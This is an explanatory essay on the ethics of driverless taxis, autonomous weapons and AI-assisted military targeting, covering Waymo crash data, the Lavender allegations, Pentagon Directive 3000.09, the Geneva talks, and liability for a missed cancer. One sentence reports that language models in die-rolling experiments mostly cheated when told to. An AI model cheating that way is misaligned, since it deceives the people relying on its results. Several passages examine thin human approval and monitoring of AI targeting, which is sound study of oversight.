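The change would put walkers at greater risk, so they could block it if it needed everyone's agreement. But riders could equally refuse to keep human drivers, because the extra risk that human drivers pose to each rider is four times the risk that the change would add for each walker. Philosophers influenced by T.M. Scanlon, who asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject, would compare the two objections, and the riders' is larger.

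The walkers would do best to propose an alternative. Suppose that driving a little slower on city streets would bring pedestrian deaths back down to 40 and add a few minutes to each rider's trip. Riders would have only a weak objection to that. The walkers can therefore reasonably reject automated cars that drive faster than necessary, although they can't reasonably insist on human drivers.

Some philosophers object to comparing risks in advance, because the people killed lose their lives, not ten chances in a million. If we consider the complaints of those who will actually be killed, each has lost as much as any other, so the two systems differ only in the number of complaints. That again favors automation, with 70 deaths to 100. But the grounds for the complaints differ. An occupant killed in an automated car had chosen a ride that was safer than the old kind. A pedestrian who never rides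 can say that other people raised her risk for their own benefit. At least ten of the 50 dead pedestrians would have survived under human driving, and possibly all 50, since the machines may cause entirely different crashes. Nobody can tell which ones would have survived.

The walkers' complaint has force under a rule proposed by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. He holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that we may override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this test, because most drivers who endanger others are also in danger from other drivers, and they all get to travel. In the example, the riders still benefit overall, but the walkers take on more risk and get nothing in return. The country could change that by slowing the cars,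 building crossings or giving walkers cheap rides. Paying the families of the dead wouldn't be enough, because the same people would still bear the extra risk.

Hansson's rule is indefinite because whether people gain an advantage depends on what their situation is compared with. The walkers may do well out of automated driving compared with having no cars at all, since ambulances and groceries reach them by road, but they do badly compared with last year. Last year seems the fairer baseline for judging a proposed change. The country should probably still switch, provided that it makes a serious effort to bring walkers' deaths back down from 50 to 40 or below. A fall in total deaths would be a poor excuse for operators to skip a cheap fix.

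### The cost of refusing

Choosing to keep human drivers also kills people. If officials in the example delay the switch by a year to protect pedestrians, ten pedestrians live and 40 occupants die. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a similar argument for Waymo's taxis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin. He compares the case to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He also wants the federal government to have the companies' data independently verified, as a medical trial would require.

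Sparrow took the argument further in a 2017 paper with Mark Howard. They argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once the cars are safer, people should no longer be allowed to drive. If a robot drove the way people do, with lapses of attention and slow reactions, we would take it off the road as we would a drunk driver. Someone who insists on driving when a safer machine is available imposes an avoidable risk on everyone nearby, and their enjoyment of driving does not justify that risk.

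Sparrow and Howard argue that driving becomes wrong when the machine poses less risk to third parties, meaning everyone outside the vehicle. A fall in total deaths is not enough, because a driver who endangers only himself is a different matter. In the example, ten more pedestrians die, so the argument succeeds only if more than ten of the 40 occupants saved would otherwise have been hit by somebody else's car.

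A duty to use a safer machine also depends on people being able to get one. Waymo's taxis serve a limited number of cities, and a nurse who drives to a night shift in the country can't use them. A careful, sober driver might object that she is safer than average and perhaps safer than the machine. Some drivers who say this are right, but many are wrong, and the law has no easy way to distinguish them. If saving lives is a reason to ban human driving, it is an even better reason for lower speed limits and alcohol locks, which are available now. Many people who favor a ban oppose these measures.

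### What the robotaxi figures show

Real robotaxis look better for pedestrians than the cars in the example. The largest set of figures comes from Waymo, which compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. At the end of 2025, after 170 million miles, the company estimated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures for June 2026 are almost the same.

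The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They found 68% fewer such crashes than among human drivers, though they had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

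| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Comparison group | All human drivers on similar streets in five areas | All human drivers in four urban areas, without freeways (222 billion miles) |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 93% fewer with injuries (7, against 93 expected) | 1, against about 4 expected |
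| Deaths | Not reported separately | None |

The IIHS result for pedestrians is compatible with anything from 97% fewer crashes to 69% more, so most of the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for people on foot comes from Waymo. That evidence is strong, since there were 7 crashes where 93 were expected. Waymo's figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths is a little less certain because it is based on about three crashes where 58 were expected. Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the police report, so a few missing reports would make a difference to that figure.

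Empty cars explain part of the fall in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that across several companies, 28% of driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Excluding empty cars raised the 28% to 44%, so they accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but only for occupants. A pedestrian faces the same danger from an empty car as from a full one, even though the empty car's trip isn't carrying anyone. The figures for pedestrians therefore don't have this bias.

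The choice of comparison group also matters. Average human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, which is appropriate if robotaxis would replace everybody. If they mostly replace taxi drivers, those drivers would be a better comparison. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans made that comparison and concluded that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. Its researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*), so there is still no reliable comparison with for-hire drivers.

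These totals don't show who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly excessive caution, which can endanger other people. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count in the company's comparison. Police data also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched in a crash like this, though people seldom stop where the Waymo did.

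Deaths are harder to judge. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. IIHS data show that human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. The researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that Waymo's rate was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. That average is a less fair comparison because, when two cars collide and someone dies, it counts one death against the miles of both cars, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that one of its cars was in.

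At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Metzger counted three for Waymo by late August 2026. The lower count is encouraging but weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer, because cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The absence of deaths in the IIHS study is even weaker evidence, because equally deadly cars would drive 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

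The engineer Philip Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculated that a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it matched a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, so they need many more miles, and Koopman has since estimated around 2 billion. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to judge deaths on their own. Its lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but nobody has yet shown that directly.

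Zipper points out that a lower death rate per mile might not mean fewer deaths, because pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more. In the invented country, 43% more driving would bring total deaths back to 100, and about 71 of the dead would be pedestrians. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by over 80% to cancel out its safety gains. This understates its case, because if each mile carries a fifth of the old risk, deaths would rise only if more than five miles were driven for every mile replaced.

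### People who never agreed

A passenger in a driverless taxi agrees to the ride, but the woman in the pedestrian case never agreed to the risk, and she could hardly have avoided the taxis without staying indoors. She had never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. If every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive, so individual consent can't be the standard for ordinary traffic.

Voting is more realistic. eWeek reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged California's lawmakers to let residents decide whether automated cars could operate in their communities. A vote would give pedestrians a say, but it wouldn't make the result fair by itself. In the invented country, 800,000 riders could outvote 200,000 walkers.

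Voters would also need to know how large the risk is, and often they can't find out. American robotaxi companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so it's impossible to know how often the others' cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla removes nearly all the important details from its crash reports, including what happened. China's government publishes no crash data, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that its censors take down people's posts about crashes involving automated cars. People who put up with a risk that nobody will describe to them haven't accepted it in any sense that matters morally.

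Agreement can also go out of date when the software changes. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a good record with the old version is little evidence about faults in the new one. Applied strictly, this would stop anyone from ever collecting enough miles to measure the death rate. A sensible compromise would be to keep the old record but require companies to show that an update hasn't increased the risk to pedestrians, cyclists or any other group.

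### People whom the software misses

An average for all pedestrians can hide differences between groups of them. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested programs that detect people in street photographs. The programs did somewhat worse on pedestrians with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

Xinyue Li and colleagues ran a larger test in 2023 with eight pedestrian detectors. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and about 7.5 points higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. It differed by only about one point between men and women. A revised version of the paper emphasizes the age gap most. That gap is also the easiest to explain, since children are smaller and take up less of a picture.

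These results don't show that robotaxis hit more children or more people with dark skin. The researchers tested their software on single photographs, whereas a moving car's cameras capture a person many times, and Waymo's cars also use radar and laser sensors, which don't rely on skin color. But the pedestrian injury data can't rule out a difference, because they cover only seven Waymo crashes and the company does not break them down by age or skin color.

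Human drivers don't treat pedestrians equally either. In a small experiment in Portland, Oregon, published in 2015, Tara Goddard and colleagues had Black and white men wait at a crosswalk, and about twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped. A machine could easily be fairer than that, but it could also be worse, and because the same software drives every car, a child who is hard for one car to detect is hard for all of them to detect. A developer can test for this before release at little cost compared with building the car, so it would be careless not to. Under Hansson's rule, it would also be unfair to release a car that made walking safer for adults but more dangerous for children, even if fewer pedestrians died overall.

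### How much safer people want machines to be

Most people want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. In a 2019 paper, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people, asking some whether they would accept a given risk from self-driving cars and others whether they would accept the same risk from human drivers. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. The cars in the invented country are only 1.4 times as safe, far below that standard. Waymo's cars would meet it, since their 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure.

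People seem to demand very safe self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that people wanted very high levels of safety before they would ride in one, partly because they distrusted algorithms and partly because they thought they drove better than average. A person who wrongly believes she is an excellent driver will turn down a car that would make her safer. Her mistake is a poor reason to keep the car from other people, and it gives pedestrians no reason to object, since their safety on foot doesn't depend on their own driving.

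Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. He has a point, but some extra caution is reasonable. A measured advantage of 10% could be an error in the data. Machines can also fail all at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Requiring a large safety margin protects against both problems, but in the invented country, waiting for cars four times as safe would mean 30 more deaths for each year of delay.

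Koopman expects people to go on judging robotaxis one crash at a time, regardless of the total number of crashes. That can be unreasonable, since a machine that causes a crash a human would have avoided may also have prevented ten others. But it makes more sense to a victim's family, who want to know about one particular death.

### Lives against answers

If a driver must answer for each of the 100 deaths under human driving, but nobody answers for any of the 70 deaths under automation, could that accountability make human driving the better system?

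Some people would say that a society whose transport kills people owes them more than a low risk of death, and that when someone dies, somebody should have to explain the death to the family. Sparrow thinks we owe as much to enemy soldiers, and it would be strange to owe our neighbors less. Requiring explanations also prevents deaths, because a company that never has to explain a crash can leave the fault unfixed. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then dragged her about 20 feet. Zipper reports that California's regulators concluded Cruise had been less than truthful about it. The woman received a settlement of roughly $10 million, but the payment could not help regulators find out what the car had done.

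The opposite view is that saving 30 lives a year matters more than having someone to explain the deaths. The people who would die under human driving would rather live, and their families would rather have them alive than have someone to question. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to a 43% higher risk of death in return for a promise that somebody would explain it afterwards. Human drivers are also less answerable than they seem in this comparison, since some flee, some die in the crash, and many don't know why they failed to brake.

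The second answer is more convincing when 30 lives are at stake, but much less so when only one or two are, because a bad software update could wipe out such a small advantage and nobody would have to explain why. The two answers are usually compatible. A regulator can require companies to publish their mileage, hand over the data after every serious crash and send someone who understands the software to meet the family. If arranging all this delayed the switch by a month, two or three more people would die in the invented country, but investigators could save more lives than that by finding the first serious fault.

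## Is it wrong to let machines decide whom to kill in war?

Unlike a driverless taxi, an autonomous weapon that kills someone may have done exactly what its makers intended. Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a battlefield to find and attack enemy soldiers without further orders. The drone makes fewer mistakes than the army's troops, and a colonel has agreed to answer for everyone it kills. Sparrow's 2007 objection, that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths, would then be much weaker. Many people would still think the army was doing something wrong, and philosophers have tried to say what it is.

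### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called in a 2013 report for a moratorium on weapons that choose whom to kill. He argued that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each death. In later work he based this mainly on dignity, arguing that a machine attacks whatever matches a pattern in its data, so its victim becomes an item to process, with no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

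In a 2012 article, the American philosopher Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill with a trial. We would not accept a death sentence from a computer, however accurate it was, because the accused is entitled to have people consider the case. Asaro thinks the right to life entitles people in war to similar consideration. In his view, killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has judged it justified.

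But soldiers under artillery fire get no hearing either. The gunners can't see or hear them if they try to surrender. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether the aircraft that bombs them has a crew, and it is hard to see what an accurate drone takes from its victims that a shell does not. The law of war also lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers without asking what each one has done, so Asaro's comparison fits an ordinary battlefield poorly. It fits much better when an army draws up a list of suspected militants and kills them at home, because putting a name on that list is a finding about a particular person.

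Letting machines decide removes the chance of mercy. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running along holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and a drone would have shot him, but Orwell saw him as "visibly a fellow-creature". Replacing soldiers with drones would be a real loss in such cases, but it would also prevent frightened or angry soldiers from shooting people they ought to spare.

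### Killing for the right reasons

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in 2015. Just war theory traditionally requires a right intention, meaning that people must fight a war for the reasons that justify it. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to individual acts of killing. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing and attacks only legitimate targets, but never counts harm to others as a reason against an act. They think it would be wrong to send him if an ordinary soldier could go instead. They conclude that it would also be wrong to send a machine, since it can't act for moral reasons at all.

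They accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and drones would wrongly kill four. Sending soldiers would then mean letting six more people die so that the killers had better motives. Armies don't usually value motives so highly. They conscript people who would rather be at home, and nobody thinks a lawful shot becomes unlawful because the soldier who fired it was thinking about his pay.

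The best reply to Purves and colleagues is that they examine the wrong party's reasons. When a soldier fires a rifle, we ask why the soldier fired, and if a drone is also a tool, we should ask why the colonel launched it. Perhaps it was to defend a town, which is as good a reason as any soldier has. This reply weakens as the drone decides more. The colonel had a reason to attack enemy soldiers in general, but if the drone had come upon Orwell's man, nobody would have had a reason to kill him in particular.

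### Respect for an enemy

In a 1972 essay, *War and Massacre*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even hostility should be a relation between people, and that we should be able to justify to an enemy whatever we do to him. Sparrow built on this idea in 2016, arguing that the relation is missing when no human decides to attack this particular person, and that sending a machine to kill people expresses deep disrespect for them.

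Jenkins and Purves replied that this would condemn cruise missiles too. An officer can show respect for the enemy by deciding carefully whether, where and against whom to use a weapon, and can do that with either one. Armies have used weapons that kill without a fresh human choice for a long time, though the person who fires them doesn't always settle the same things:

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What remains open |
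|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | A particular target | Whether anyone else arrives during the flight |
| Artillery | A place and a time | Who is there when the shells land |
| Mine | A place and a trigger | Who sets it off, perhaps years later |
| Autonomous drone | An area, a period and a description of targets | Who fits the description, and where and when they die |

Mines are the closest precedent for the drone, and an awkward one for its defenders. About 160 states belong to the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, largely because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. A drone that can is better in that respect. But the comparison with artillery works only if the person launching the drone decides about as much as a gunner does. A drone that searches one hillside for tanks for an hour is a lot like artillery. If it searches a province for "fighters" for a month, it makes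 most of the decision itself, and Sparrow's objection is much harder to answer.

### Could machines commit fewer war crimes?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks the moral case may favor letting machines decide. He argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It feels no fear or wish for revenge, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the law of war and block any that violated it.

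His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The US government has made a similar case. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it said that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

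Arkin has better evidence about soldiers than about machines. His governor would work only if software could recognize a surrender or a wounded man in battle, which he presents as a goal for research. Even a lower rate of mistakes might not mean fewer victims. If soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in 1,000 attacks, drones that wrongly kill four in the same number of attacks are better. But if drones are so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 attacks, they will wrongly kill twelve.

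Another difficulty is that some war crimes are official policy. A soldier told to shoot prisoners may refuse, but the language models in the die-rolling experiments mostly cheated when people told them to. An ethical governor would help only if the officers who gave the order could not switch it off.

Still, Arkin's argument is a serious challenge to the three objections. If machines did spare many civilians, it would be hard to tell those civilians' families that the enemy's dignity required a human to do the killing. The objections are more persuasive when the reduction in civilian deaths is small or unproven.

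### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of a war crime without ordering one. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for a crime by his forces if:

- they were under his effective command and control, and the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly;
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing such crimes or were about to; and
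- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

Command responsibility under Article 28 presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone that bombs surrendering soldiers has not committed one, because it has no guilty mind, so Article 28 does not make its commander responsible. The commander also can't punish the drone.

Prosecutors could charge the commander with the attack itself, but the court normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows that one attack in a hundred goes wrong does not know that a particular attack will. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

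Commanders often escape conviction for their troops' crimes, even when the troops are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose Congolese militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. The commander of an autonomous drone could make a similar argument about distance, and might add that the army's tests had shown the drone to be reliable.

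That defense should fail if he never looked at the tests. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military. Sending out a drone without knowing how it behaves near civilians would plausibly break that rule. But breaking it isn't automatically a crime, and the United States hasn't joined the protocol. The United States, Russia, China and Israel also don't belong to the court.

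Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons disagree about how much this matters. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the chair of the Geneva talks said that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in the law of war, which binds states and individuals but not machines. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. They are right that commanders keep all their duties when they use autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, an American presidential memorandum of June 2026 also states that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. But a prosecutor still needs an offense to charge them with. A law against recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon would supply one without requiring anyone to decide whether machines can commit crimes.

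### Approval in 20 seconds

In most reported uses of AI in targeting, software proposes targets and a person approves them. The best-known allegations concern the Israeli system Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew that around 10% of the identifications were wrong.

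The Israeli army disputed this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. It had earlier acknowledged using a different system, Habsora, to help produce targets quickly in Gaza. The figures of 20 seconds and 10%, however, rest on anonymous testimony.

If the testimony is accurate, the check did very little to prevent mistakes. Suppose ten of every 100 people on the list are there by mistake and two of those ten are women. A reviewer who removes only the women approves 98 targets, eight of them wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to about 8%.

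In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. Both accounts could be true if the chatbot produced a list and officers approved it. How long people spent on each target depends on how many teams were working, which can't be worked out from the total. A single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds per target, while fifty teams would have had 72 minutes.

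An American strike during the war has increased the worry about AI targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation after a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. We can't tell from the location alone whether software, an old map or a tired analyst was to blame, so it would be a mistake to treat the deaths as proof of what AI targeting does.

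A quick approval can still be a decision. A soldier who returns fire may take less than a second, and an officer who has studied a target for a week can approve the strike in a moment. The crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes and still got it wrong. A 20-second approval is a decision in Moor's narrow sense, but it usually isn't one in his broad sense, because the officer hasn't investigated anything. An officer who sees only a name and a score, and has a hundred more to review, has no way to reach a different conclusion from the software's.

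An army could test whether its officers are really deciding by slipping false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many they reject. It could also record how often they refuse real targets. If they almost never do, the software may be excellent, but the army shouldn't present their approvals as independent judgments.

American doctrine is moving further from human approval of each attack. An April 2026 revision, described in a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under such a system, an attack goes ahead if the officer monitoring it is distracted, whereas it would not if the officer had to approve it first. The revision warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

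### American rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand or approve each attack, but people must decide how, when, where and why to use it, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons.

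Much of the directive is about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and if it can't stay within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. If machine learning changes how it operates, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but a law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The directive doesn't cover mines.

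The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the weapons are. A drone that could choose its own targets therefore counts as semi-autonomous as long as its crew chooses them, and the crew could stop choosing them without changing the software. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need updating.

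On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon had not made a new version public by late September, reports Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. In July, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would define what "appropriate" judgment involves. The law would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such records would make it much easier to question a commander afterwards.

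It is unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten positions.

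The Pentagon is also in a hurry. In February it rejected Anthropic's condition that the company's products not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026)). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

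### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement. Their text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries also got the experts to remove a requirement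 that a person verify any AI-identified target before a strike. That requirement would have ruled out the drone in the opening example and forced armies to say what counts as verifying.

Far fewer states were opposed in New York. On October 29, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained (Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). The Red Cross cited those 163 states when it urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty. But such resolutions aren't binding, and supporting one is easier than accepting limits on one's own weapons. When the convention's members met in Geneva the following month, about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable.

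| | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red Cross | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest |
| About 100 states | Binding rules soon |
| United States | Existing law is enough; in October it proposed spending five years on a non-binding text |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, with national guidelines |
| China | A binding treaty "when conditions have matured" |

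The Geneva conference ended early on November 21. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) describes a night of argument over a few words, after Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

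Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)). Supporters of a treaty could instead take the issue to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They would probably get a stronger text there, but without the countries whose weapons worry them most. But countries negotiated the treaty against antipersonnel mines outside the convention, and many armies gave up their mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

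### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

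The two governments were more precise in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both sides put it in writing. Bessent's version extends beyond that one decision, which a handful of people would make, to every military decision made with AI. But it requires only that humans be "involved", and an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list meets that requirement.

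## Who must pay when an AI system injures or kills someone?

Outside war, people injured by someone else's machine, and relatives of people killed by one, can usually sue for compensation. Because liability doesn't always require fault, they can do so even while philosophers disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap. But it may be unfair to make a careful company pay, and money may not be enough for the victim.

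### A missed cancer

Suppose a clinic uses a program to read chest scans. When the program finds nothing suspicious, it sends the patient an all-clear letter, and no doctor looks at the scan. A 58-year-old woman receives one of these letters, and 14 months later her doctors find a large tumor in her lung. It was on the original scan, faint and partly hidden behind a rib. Surgery would probably have cured her when the scan was taken, but it can't now.

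Everyone took reasonable care. The developer had tested the program on scans from dozens of hospitals, and the clinic had studied the results before buying the program and checked its performance every month. The program misses 40 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with the 80 that the clinic's radiologists used to miss.

Under *negligence* law, the patient must prove that somebody owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused her loss by doing so. She can't prove the carelessness, so she bears the whole loss.

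Strict liability for products removes that obstacle. She would have to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. She could still lose, because a program that misses 4% of cancers may not be defective. An even stricter rule would make the developer pay for every harmful miss, much as workers' compensation covers injuries at work regardless of fault.

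| Rule | What the patient must prove besides her loss and its cause | Does she win? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless | No |
| Strict liability for defects | The program was less safe than it should have been | Only if missing this tumor counts as a defect |
| Liability for every harmful miss | Nothing | Yes |

Causation can be hard to prove under any of these rules. The program didn't give her cancer, so she has to show that earlier treatment would probably have worked.

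### Why a careful company might have to pay

Many people think that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, told the state's legislators that "those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks and responsibilities", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

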